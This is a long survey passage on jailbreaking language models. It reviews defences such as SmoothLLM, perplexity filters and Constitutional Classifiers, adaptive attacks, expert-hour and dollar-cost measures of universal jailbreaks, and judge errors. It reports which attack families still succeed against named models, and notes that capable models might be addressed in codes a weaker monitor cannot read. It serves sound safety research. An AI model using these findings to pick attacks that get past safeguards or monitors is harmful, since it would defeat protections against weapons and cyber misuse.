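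A month later, *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) introduced a defence of the same name, which relies on the fact that a GCG suffix usually stops working when a tenth of its characters are changed at random. The defence makes several copies of each prompt, changes random characters in each, and has the model answer them all. If more than half the answers comply with a harmful request, it returns one of those. Otherwise it returns one of the others. With enough copies, this reduced GCG's success rate from 98% on Vicuna and about 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both.

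The defence multiplies the number of answers the model must produce, and its random changes can also damage ordinary questions. In one setting with 20 copies, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

Both teams also tried attacks adapted to their own defences. Jain and colleagues made the GCG search favour natural-looking text, but it rarely found a suffix that passed the stricter filter and still worked. Robey and colleagues' adapted attack did no better than the ordinary one. These results offer limited reassurance, because both adapted attacks were versions of GCG, which is slow and unreliable even against an undefended model. Jain and colleagues warned that a more powerful search might change the results.

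Attackers could write readable prompts instead of finding a better search method. PAIR's prompts are in ordinary English, which still makes sense with a few typing errors. SmoothLLM only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, but reduced it much more on GPT-3.5. Averaged over four models, SmoothLLM reduced PAIR's success rate by 60% and a perplexity filter reduced it by 32%.

The arithmetic of voting helps explain this. If random changes defeat an attack in 80% of copies, a vote of ten copies stops the attack about 99% of the time. But if the changes defeat a readable attack in only 30% of copies, the same vote stops it 15% of the time, which is worse than using a single copy. Robey and colleagues' mathematical guarantee for SmoothLLM covers only attacks that fail once enough characters change.

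Later tests of perplexity filters had similar results. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a filter for Gemini 1.5 worked extremely well against unreadable text hidden in emails and poorly against readable attacks. Code, web addresses and mathematics can also have high perplexity, so a filter may flag them by mistake. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), an automated attack on Qwen2.5 raised the highest perplexity in the text in only 2 of 21 examples. Perplexity also varied so much between examples that no single threshold would have separated attacks from ordinary text.

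The 2023 measurements were sound for GCG suffixes, the attack the teams used. But that attack has transferred worst to recent frontier models, so stopping it is weak evidence of how well a current service is protected.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapted

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations re-tested 12 published defences. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, report that attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero.

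Two of the defences rearrange or mark up a prompt so that an AI agent doesn't obey instructions hidden in text it reads. A standard set of fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time. A third defence adds protective text to the prompt to prevent jailbreaks, and two adapted attacks had success rates of 96% and 98% against it. The team also ran a competition with over 500 human participants, whose attacks succeeded in every scenario where all the fixed attacks had failed.

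The 12 defences included circuit breakers, which had also held up well against single messages but then failed against conversations that escalated gradually. In both cases, the low attack success rate reflected the attacks used in the original test, but readers could easily attribute it to the defence.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and did not try to measure how much harder each defence made an attack. They argue that a defence isn't secure if someone can beat it by running ordinary hardware for a day. That is a reasonable standard for a claim of security, but a defence that adds a day's work to an attack could still be useful. They also tested each defence by itself, while companies usually combine several.

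### The model and the service around it

Claude and ChatGPT are guarded systems, with protections around the model that a download of Llama 2 doesn't include. A classifier, usually a smaller model trained to recognise harmful content, may block a request before the main model answers. Another may check the answer as it is written and stop it partway. The company can also monitor accounts, ban users who repeatedly attack the system, and fix jailbreaks it learns about.

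An attack has to get past all of these to succeed. Suppose it works on the bare model 80% of the time, gets past the input classifier 20% of the time and gets past the output classifier 10% of the time. If the three were independent, it would succeed against the service 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.6% of the time. Real layers are not independent, because a disguise that gets past one may get past the others. The success rate against the whole service could be anywhere from zero to 10%, and testing the bare model can't narrow that range.

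Account bans matter most for attacks that need many attempts. An attacker using Best-of-N jailbreaking can send 10,000 versions of a single request, which gives a company that monitors its users many chances to notice and ban the account. A researcher running a model on a private machine doesn't face that risk.

The extra layers can also have weaknesses that the main model lacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute pointed out in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that an attacker might talk to a capable model in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model can't read. So more capable models could be easier to attack if their monitors don't improve too.

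Even a single setting can change how often attacks succeed. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compared xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on and off in otherwise identical tests. Turning reasoning on lowered the success rate of multi-message attacks by about 45 percentage points. Someone using a product built on the model might not know which setting it uses.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed tests of a guarded system. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which they call a constitution, and used a language model to generate training examples from it. The forbidden content concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained one classifier on users' messages and another on the model's answers.

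The team invited 405 people, including experienced testers, to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. They spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nobody got more than six answers with detail similar to an unguarded model's.

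One entry at first appeared to succeed because a mistake in the surrounding software let participants see up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this mistake.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use, so the team built a more practical version focused on chemical weapons. On a set of automated jailbreak attempts, the guarded model refused more than 95%, compared with 14% without classifiers. The new version raised refusals in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. These figures don't apply to the prototype, which people spent 3,000 hours attacking. The new version was tested only on the automated attempts.

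A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that further testing had found ways past the original design. Some attacks spread a harmful request through a longer harmless text. Others had the model disguise its answer, and the output classifier could miss the harm because it never saw the user's message. The team replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the conversation before it.

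That classifier took 50% more compute to run, so the team added a lighter first check and sent only suspicious conversations to the classifier. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity. The model has already produced this activity while writing its answer, so the probe adds almost no compute. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

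The table compares the four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Computing cost (original = 100) | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair of classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
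| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The large fall in cost is fairly certain, but the gain in robustness is less certain. If the final system had been exactly as vulnerable as the original, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The team also changed the questions and rewards between some rounds, and the classifiers protected different Claude models.

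Most of the drop in refusals since 2025 also seems to have come from something other than the new design. Cunningham and colleagues compare their system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the 2025 system, but their rebuilt version of the original pair had a rate of only 0.073%.

In an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that got the final system to answer all eight questions at half the normal detail. Participants in Anthropic's reward programme also found no such attack on the two-stage design, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The testing of the final system therefore doesn't rule out a successful attack by a more skilled group.

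This is still much stronger evidence than the tests of 2023. The attackers knew they were facing a defence, could earn money by beating it and could change their approach as they went. But Anthropic tested its own product, and only on questions about weapons of mass destruction. The classifiers may offer no protection against requests outside the categories they were trained on.

### Counting expert hours

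The UK AI Security Institute tests companies' safeguards before and after release. By December 2025 it had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested. A pass-or-fail result can't distinguish a strong defence from a weak one if every system eventually fails, so the institute also records how long its experts need to find a jailbreak.

The best-known comparison in the AI Security Institute's inaugural report covers two leading systems released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak to the first system, but more than 7 hours to jailbreak the second, which required a new method. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations".

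That description slightly overstates the evidence. The institute did not name the two systems, and it reports large differences between companies even among recent releases, so part of the gap could be due to which company built each system. Two systems are also too few to establish a trend. The comparison does show that at least one company had made a universal jailbreak for biological misuse much harder to find.

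Progress was weaker outside biological misuse. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute, contrasts 5 hours for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Companies have built some of their classifiers for particular dangers, and biological weapons are among those they defend against most heavily. A success rate averaged over many kinds of request can hide this difference, as can a test that uses only the best-protected kind.

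The institute found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. Scores on the GPQA science questions accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how often attacks succeeded (R² = 0.097). Panfilov and colleagues had found that more capable targets were harder to jailbreak, but their attackers were language models of limited ability. The institute's data came from people in a public competition to attack AI agents. A capable target may resist a weak automated attacker without being any safer from a skilled person. The institute attributes strong safeguards mainly to how much effort a company puts into them.

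Expert time is easier to interpret than a success rate near zero, but it has its own problems:

- It measures how long a jailbreak takes to find, not how long it takes to use. Once someone publishes the 7-hour jailbreak, the next person may need only minutes, unless the company fixes it first.
- It depends on the expert. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack.
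- It depends on the expert's tools, which improve. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced that automated search could produce universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say that companies can usually fix a particular jailbreak once they know about it, but argue that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report what they find. How long a jailbreak keeps working against a service therefore depends partly on whether the person who finds it tells the company.

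### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in California, measures the difficulty of jailbreaking in dollars. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 known jailbreak techniques and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500. The team ran all the attacks in June and July 2026 on the leading models of four companies, through the companies' own services.

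They count an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. An attack first had to work on at least half of eight requests in an area, then on at least half of 24 others. The team then tried the attacks that passed both stages on all 72 requests. This definition is looser than Anthropic's, which required an answer to every question in its tests.

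| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

The cost was only $24 for cyberattacks, Grok 4.5's weakest area. Two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks in the test.

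The $14,000 figure is a statistical minimum, and FAR.AI did not break anything at that price. Finding no successes in 1,000 random attacks is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, or one in 260. A longer search that still found nothing would have raised the minimum.

All the techniques that worked belonged to known classes of attack, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) says that other companies already run defences against them in their products. It also says that some of the successful jailbreaks used parts that anyone could find online in about 15 minutes. Timm and colleagues mostly rewrote the techniques instead of copying published prompts, because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording. In mid-2026, old techniques in new wording still worked reliably on two of the four leading models, but not on the other two.

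A newer model was not always safer. The tester found ten universal jailbreaks for biological threats on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but found at least as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3 in the other four areas.

Errors by the automated judge make even that one improvement uncertain. Checked against human labels on 600 replies, the judge wrongly counted only 2.3% of failures as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes. If those errors were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every request would score about 76%, barely above the threshold. In biology the judge missed 33% of successes, so the same attack would score about 67% and fall below the threshold. The errors can't have been completely even, since Grok 4.3 did have universal jailbreaks in biology. But the published counts are probably too low, and a count of zero is weaker evidence in biology than elsewhere. The errors hardly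 affect the ranking, because the gap is between counts in the hundreds and zero.

A more important limit is that every attack was fixed in advance and, unlike PAIR and TAP, didn't change in response to the model's replies. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, says that the leaderboard is not the hardest possible test. In Franco's tests, for example, TAP succeeded on some requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a model for which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. The leaderboard also doesn't check whether the answers are accurate, and the dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

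Experts who could adapt their attacks also had more success against OpenAI's models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 says that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing up to the launch, some of them within hours. The institute's testers had far more access than an ordinary user, and OpenAI may have fixed what they found before FAR.AI ran its test. Even so, jailbreaks may exist for models that the leaderboard lists as "none found".

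Other rankings partly support the leaderboard. In August 2026, F5, which sells security products, put Claude Fable 5 at the top of its own index and Grok 4.5 at the bottom (*Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not*). There is still no agreed way to compare safeguards between companies (*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*), so a model's exact position depends on the test.

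FAR.AI's July results predate Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Claude Fable 5's clean record may not hold for its successors. Gemini 3.1 Pro's poor record may not apply to Gemini 4, because Google could have added the missing defences without new research.

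## Old attacks and newer models compared under one protocol

If an attack scores 94% in one paper and 5% in a later one, the later model may be better defended, or the later team may have used harder requests, a stricter judge or a worse implementation of the attack. Two 2026 studies remove much of this ambiguity by running the same attacks on older and newer models, with the same requests and judge.

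### Rebuilding thirty attacks

In the larger study, *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang and colleagues first rebuilt 30 published attacks to see whether the original results held up. AI agents did most of the work. One read the paper and wrote a plan, a second wrote the program, and a third checked the program against the plan and sent it back if anything was missing. For 22 of the attacks, the agents could also consult the original researchers' code. Rebuilding an attack took 28 minutes on average.

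The team then ran each attack on a model from its original paper, with the original requests and, where practical, the original judge. For 28 of the 30 attacks, that model was GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, the rebuilt attacks scored 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. Gaps in opposite directions partly cancel in that figure, and the average gap regardless of direction was 5.7 points. Individual results ranged from 16 points below the published score to 20 above it. TAP, for example, had a published success rate of 94% on GPT-4o and scored 86% when rebuilt.

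The average gap is also small partly because attacks that fell more than 10 points short of their published score got a second round of repairs, while attacks that exceeded theirs did not. The repairs cut the average shortfall of six attacks from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without them, the overall average would have been about 1.5 points below the published scores, which is still close.

So the published success rates on GPT-4 and GPT-4o are mostly reproducible, but they may still be invalid, because scoring a rebuilt attack with the original judge repeats that judge's mistakes.

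The study also suggests that an old attack may fail a retest partly because it was reproduced imperfectly. For five attacks, the study compared versions built from the attack's paper alone with versions built with the help of the original code. The paper-only versions averaged 66.5%, while those built with the code averaged 86.3%, and one attack gained 48.6 points. Papers often leave out details such as default settings and how many times to retry.

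### Ten models and one judge

For the main comparison, the team ran all 30 attacks on ten models. The requests came from AdvBench and GPT-4o judged every reply. These are the averages for five of the models:

| Target | Average success rate of the 30 attacks |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.13% |

The drop from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 is some of the best evidence that a newer frontier model resists old attacks better, because the same people measured both models in the same way. But part of the drop probably comes from how the attacks were selected. Researchers publish attacks that work, and nearly all of these had worked on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Hardly anyone could have tuned them on GPT-5.1, which came out in late 2025. Attacks chosen for their success on one model would tend to do worse on the other, even if the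 two were equally robust.

The results for Qwen3-14B suggest that this selection isn't the whole explanation. The attacks succeeded almost as often on Qwen3-14B as on GPT-4o, even though it is newer and Fang and colleagues didn't use it to check any of the published results. Of the 30 attacks, 20 succeeded at least half the time on six or more of the ten models. Attacks made for one model can evidently work well on others, so better defences must explain part of GPT-5.1's lower average.

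Averages hide a great deal here. Six attacks never succeeded on GPT-5.1, including TAP, which ran with its original settings and so without a newer attacker model. But two versions of a 2025 attack called JAIL-CON succeeded 94% and 90% of the time, and an attack from October 2024 called AIR succeeded 78% of the time. (The six failures include an attack named AIM. This is Alphabet Index Mapping, a coded-text attack from 2025, and not the role-play prompt of the same name, so its zero is no evidence about role-play.)

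GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average attack success rate of the five models, and half of the attacks never worked on it. But a low average is weak reassurance, because an attacker needs only one method that works. One attack succeeded 82% of the time and another 51.1%, and together they account for nearly half of the model's average. TEMPEST, which was not among the 30 attacks, succeeded on 73% of requests to the same model in Young's test.

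On GPT-3.5, by contrast, each of the 30 attacks succeeded at least half the time. A researcher who tested a new attack only on that model would have learned very little about how effective the attack was.

### The best method depends on the target

Fang and colleagues also grouped the attacks by how they search for a prompt. Attacks that revise their prompts using the target's replies had the highest average success rate across all ten models, at 60.3%. On GPT-4, these attacks averaged 71.5%, compared with 45.0% for attacks that try many independent variants. The order was reversed on GPT-5.1, where attacks that use the target's replies averaged 26.8% and those that try independent variants averaged 50.9%. In a 2026 conference talk, Fang and colleagues suggested that feedback helps only when a model's refusals contain information the attacker can use.

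The reversal in ranking depends on a single attack, JAIL-CON, that was counted twice. Only five of the attacks try independent variants, and two of those are the versions of JAIL-CON that did so well on GPT-5.1. The other three average about 23.5%, slightly below the group that uses feedback.

The format of the request also mattered, and its effect differed between models. Three attacks that write the request as code, a database query or an equation had an average success rate of 65.2% on GPT-5.1 and 2.1% on GPT-OSS-120B, although OpenAI released both models in 2025. Fang and colleagues think a commercial assistant has to handle structured requests well, which may make it more vulnerable to harmful requests in the same format. This is plausible, but results from two models and three attacks aren't enough to test it.

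Eleven attacks that encode, scramble or otherwise hide the request had an average success rate of 26.0% on GPT-5.1. Without the two JAIL-CON attacks, the average is about 11%, so most of the older ways of hiding a request had become fairly weak against this model.

The study doesn't cover GCG or any other white-box attack. It also runs each attack with the budget its inventors chose, and some use far more text per request than others. A high score may therefore reflect a larger budget as well as a better method.

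### Replies that only look like successes

All of these figures depend on the judge. *JailMeter* (July 2026) directly tests how far earlier judges can be trusted. It used 11 attacks to put 60 harmful questions to GPT-4o mini, set aside the open refusals, and labelled 330 of the remaining replies by hand. A reply counted as a success only if the model understood the original question and answered it completely, and only 73 of the 330 met that standard.

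The team then applied the judging methods of earlier papers to the same replies. The middle column gives the share of each method's reported successes that matched the human labels. The last column gives the share of the real successes that the method found.

| Judging method | Reported successes that were real | Real successes found |
|---|---|---|
| *JailbreakRadar* | 23.6% | 98.6% |
| Past-tense study | 39.9% | 75.3% |
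| HarmBench, general model with instructions | 52.7% | 80.8% |
| HarmBench, trained classifier | 53.4% | 84.9% |
| StrongREJECT | 69.2% | 25.7% |
| *JailMeter* | 93.2% | 94.5% |

The choice of judge can greatly change the success rate calculated from the same replies. If all the replies outside the labelled set were failures, the attacks succeeded in 11% of the 660 attempts according to the human labels. The rate would be 21% with the judge from the past-tense study, 46% with the *JailbreakRadar* judge and 4% with StrongREJECT.

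Some of this disagreement is about what counts as a successful jailbreak. The *JailbreakRadar* judge counts a reply that engages with the harmful question, while *JailMeter* requires a complete answer. The stricter definition isn't always better, because a partial answer about weapons could still matter. It also favours the *JailMeter* method, which its inventors designed to apply it. Most of the older methods ran on GPT-4o mini here, whichever model their inventors had used.

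A method that combines a refusal word list with Llama Guard found none of the 73 real successes, which looks too poor a result to accept without question. Llama Guard caught about half of the jailbreaks when Chao and colleagues compared it with human experts, so the zero here may reflect this team's setup.

A stronger model doesn't necessarily make a better judge. When GPT-5.1 applied the StrongREJECT method, it found no real successes. The *JailbreakRadar* method was less accurate with GPT-4o mini than with the older GPT-3.5. The researchers attribute this to more capable models following their instructions more faithfully, even when those instructions are too strict or too generous.

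*Jailbreak Foundry* used GPT-4o as its judge. When GPT-4o ran the *JailMeter* procedure, only 76.8% of the successes it reported were real, compared with 93.2% for GPT-4o mini. *Jailbreak Foundry* gave GPT-4o different instructions, so the error rate may not be the same. Even so, the paper's average attack success rates may be too high, perhaps more so for some models than for others.

### Eleven attacks on twelve models

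*JailMeter* next used a cheaper version of its judge to score the 11 attacks on four Llama models and eight GPT models. Newer models generally resisted the attacks better, but small models sometimes resisted only because they couldn't follow complicated prompts.

Several attacks also did much worse than their original papers had reported, mostly those that restate the request, split it into parts or revise it repeatedly. With each change, the prompt can drift from the original question, until the model answers a different question without refusing. A judge that looks for willingness to answer counts that as a success. Nikolić and colleagues had worried about the same problem with PAIR.

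So some published successes were probably never successes. The number is unknown because the team did not rescore the replies from the original papers.

The low scores may also have another cause. The researchers prepared their prompts with Llama-2-7B-chat or GPT-4o mini, using one of these as the stand-in target where an attack needed one. For an attack like PAIR, sending those prompts to a newer model tests whether they transfer, which is harder than building new prompts against that model. The decline on newer models is therefore good evidence that saved prompts work less well, but weaker evidence that the methods behind them do. *Jailbreak Foundry* ran each attack on each target and also found a large decline between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, so a general decline is fairly well supported for OpenAI's models.

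### Does a larger model resist better?

Newer models are often larger too, so comparing models by release date can't separate the effect of size from the effects of other changes. Four studies looked at size more directly, and their results seem at first to contradict one another.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* examined the effect of model size separately from that of safety training. Its researchers trained most of their models, which ranged from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, on simple classification tasks such as recognising spam, then used GCG to make the models give wrong answers. Without safety training, larger models resisted the attack better on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest model in the Pythia family almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, one Pythia model was easier to fool than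 another about fifty times smaller.

The result was much clearer for chat versions of Qwen2.5, which had safety training. From 500 million to 14 billion parameters, each larger model resisted the suffixes better. The team counted only requests that a model had refused before the attack, so the trend isn't explained by smaller models refusing fewer requests to begin with.

Size seems to make safety training more effective, but it doesn't replace it. In further experiments, larger models needed fewer examples of attacks in training to reach the same level of resistance, although the training used more computing power. Larger models were also more resistant when the attack string moved to a slightly different place in the prompt, but none reliably resisted attacks when it moved to the beginning.

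*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), the widest survey of small models, tested 59 models with up to 5 billion parameters, using 70 harmful questions asked plainly and through 11 attacks. It found almost no overall relationship between model size and average success rate. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1 and shows how closely two orderings agree, was +0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero.

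That average combines opposite effects. For AutoDAN, which mutates hand-written jailbreak prompts, the correlation with size was +0.44, so larger models tended to be more vulnerable. For SimpleAdaptive, which pairs a long prepared prompt with a suffix found by search, it was +0.50. Correlations with general ability were even stronger. Models with higher scores on the MMLU exam answered fewer plain harmful questions (−0.71) but complied more often when Crescendo escalated its requests gradually (+0.54).

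MobiLlama-0.5B, one of the weakest models, answered 52.9% of the harmful questions when Wang and colleagues asked them directly. Crescendo, a far more sophisticated multi-turn attack, succeeded only 1.4% of the time because the model lost track of the conversation. The low rate therefore doesn't mean that the model resists Crescendo in any useful sense.

The arithmetic is simple. An attack succeeds if the model follows the prompt and then doesn't refuse, so

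P(success) = P(follows the prompt) × P(answers, given that it follows).

Suppose a small model answers 60% of the harmful requests it understands and a large one answers 30%. Both understand plain requests, but the small model can follow only 20% of complicated prompts and the large one 90%. With these invented numbers, the success rates are:

| | Plain request | Complicated prompt |
|---|---|---|
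| Small model | 1.0 × 0.6 = 60% | 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% |
| Large model | 1.0 × 0.3 = 30% | 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% |

The large model is more cautious than the other model in both columns, but it looks more than twice as vulnerable to the complicated prompt.

Real model families are messier. Wang and colleagues also tested two larger models for comparison, which allows a rough check within families:

| | StableLM 2, 1.6B | StableLM 2, 12B | Qwen3, 0.6B | Qwen3, 14B |
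|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 75.7% | 18.6% | 35.7% | 20.0% |
| AutoDAN | 65.7% | 85.7% | 48.6% | 10.0% |
| SimpleAdaptive | 80.0% | 94.3% | 41.4% | 95.7% |
| Crescendo | 45.7% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 45.7% |

In both families, the larger model was better at refusing plain requests but worse at resisting SimpleAdaptive. Against each of the other two attacks, the larger model did better in one family and worse in the other. Something besides size must therefore affect robustness, and differences in safety training are the obvious candidate.

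A reported success on a very small model may also be less meaningful, because some of the replies counted as jailbreaks just repeated a generic phrase. The study used the trained HarmBench classifier as its judge, and nearly half of the successes that classifier reported in the *JailMeter* comparison were false positives.

### Why the other two studies seem to disagree

*Turning Logic Against Itself* (Sachdeva, Hazra and Gurevych, 2025) found that larger models were consistently more vulnerable than smaller ones from the same families to POATE, a jailbreak that depends on the model's ability to reason. Across three sets of 50 requests, the attack's success rate was about 8 to 12 percentage points higher on the larger models, on average. A reply counted as harmful only if both GPT-4 and a human reader judged it harmful, which makes the scoring more reliable than in most of these studies.

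Four of the comparisons used open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters. The fifth treated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o as the smaller and larger members of one family. OpenAI has not published their sizes, and they differ by a generation, so this pair is weak evidence about the effect of size. The overall result fits the arithmetic above, since an attack that relies on a model's reasoning has more reasoning ability to exploit in a larger model.

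In the most recent study, by contrast, larger models tended to resist better. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested seven open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters in November 2026, using plain requests and simple attacks such as role-play and basic codes. The correlation between model size and attack success was −0.64 (p = 0.12). If size made no difference, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

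This result doesn't show that size is irrelevant. With only seven models, a rank correlation has to be stronger than about 0.79 in either direction to pass the usual 5% test, so the study could have confirmed only a very strong relationship. The models also came from five companies that trained them differently. Mistral-7B answered 46% of plain harmful requests, for example, while Qwen2.5-7B, which is the same size, answered 4%.

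Niloy and Rahaman's study also shows how a faulty judge can make a newer model look much less safe than its predecessor. A program that searched for refusal phrases gave attack success rates of 16.8% for Llama-3-8B and 40.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. When a language model judged the replies instead, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%. The program's list contained only straight apostrophes, but Llama 3.1 often wrote "can't" with a curly one. As a result, the program counted at least 49 refusals among the model's 250 replies as successes, which accounts for most of the gap.

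The second judge also has problems. It was Phi-4, one of the seven models under test, and Niloy and Rahaman had not validated it against human labels. It counted partial answers as successes and rated only 2.6% of all replies as fully harmful.

Differences in the attacks tested explain most of the disagreement among the four studies. Nonsense suffixes and plain requests require little capability from a model, so additional size mainly makes safety training more effective. POATE and SimpleAdaptive require more capability, and larger models are better at following them. A study that averages over both kinds of attack can find a correlation near zero even when size strongly affects each kind, because the effects run in opposite directions. The rest of the disagreement probably comes from small samples and from comparing models across companies, whose training differs enough to hide the effect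 of size.

### Training and release date

A model's training predicts its vulnerability to jailbreaks better than its size does, although the evidence comes mostly from comparing models that companies had already released. Wang and colleagues compared two 2-billion-parameter versions of MiniCPM, one trained only on examples of good answers and one that also had preference training. The version with preference training answered 45.7% of plain harmful questions, compared with 18.6% for the other, and the average attack success rate across all tests was 60.5%, compared with 41.7%.

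This seems to conflict with Meade and colleagues' finding that models with preference training resisted nonsense suffixes best. The results probably differ because the preferences rewarded different things. If the raters or the data favour helpful answers and the data include few refusals, preference training can teach a model to comply. The name of a training method is therefore a poor guide to its effect on safety.

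Size also can't explain the differences in attack success among three models with 1.5 billion parameters each. All three had learned to reason from a larger model's answers. Attacks succeeded an average of 28.9% of the time against DeepSeek's version, and 6.7% and 1.6% of the time against the other two, whose training data included reasoning about safety.

A model's release date is useful mainly as a hint about its training, and newer models should improve most against attacks that are already public. Sachdeva and colleagues' results fit that expectation. The table compares two Meta models of similar size, released a year apart, with results averaged across the study's three sets of requests.

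| Attack | Llama-2-7B-chat (2023) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| GCG (2023) | 17.3% | 10.7% |
| DeepInception (2023) | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| POATE (2025) | 37.3% | 67.3% |

Llama 3.1 was safer than the older model against both 2023 attacks but much more vulnerable to the newer attack, POATE. Tests with only the 2023 attacks would have shown steady progress. Meta's training may have covered the older attacks, Llama 3.1 may reason well enough for POATE to work on it, or both.

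However, an attack can still work long after it becomes public. AIR was about a year old when OpenAI released GPT-5.1, and it still succeeded on 78% of requests. A new release also doesn't always improve on the one before, as *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* suggests for Claude Fable 5.1.

### The outcome for each attack family

The table below places each attack family under the outcome that best describes its history. Many-shot jailbreaking appears under "patched" because later commercial models were patched against it, although it first needed a strong model, since early models couldn't read such long prompts. Suffixes appear under "worked only on weak models" even though they worked on GPT-4, a frontier model in 2023, because GPT-4's early defences also failed against most of the popular role-play prompts.

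The outcome for a family of attacks describes how that family performs by itself, but an old attack can remain useful as part of a new one. The 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* include role-play, suffixes and codes, and some combine several techniques.

| Attack family | Outcome | Main evidence | Main exception | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
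| Role-play prompts shared online | Patched | The average of 55 prompts fell from 68.5% on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 to 10.3% on the November version | New role-play prompts still worked on small open-weight models in August 2026 | Strong for GPT-3.5, because the same team ran the same test on dated versions. Weak for role-play in general on frontier models |
| Suffixes built on small models | Worked only on weak models | Suffixes transferred to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 but had no effect on Llama-2-7B-chat or Gemma-7B. Strings built on Qwen3-4B worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | An attacker who has a model's parameters can still find suffixes for many small models | Moderate. The results for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 come from prompt injection |
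| Coded text and less common languages | Needed a strong model | With the Caesar cipher, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 gave no valid replies, while 73.4% of GPT-4's were unsafe | OpenAI seems to have patched Base64 on GPT-4 within months | Strong that the attack needs a capable model. Weak on how often the newest models comply |
| Long prompts filled with examples | Patched | 256 examples worked consistently on Claude 2.0. A later test found 0.0% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The same later test found 25.4% on Qwen3-235B | Moderate. Different teams tested the old and new models, and much longer prompts might still work |
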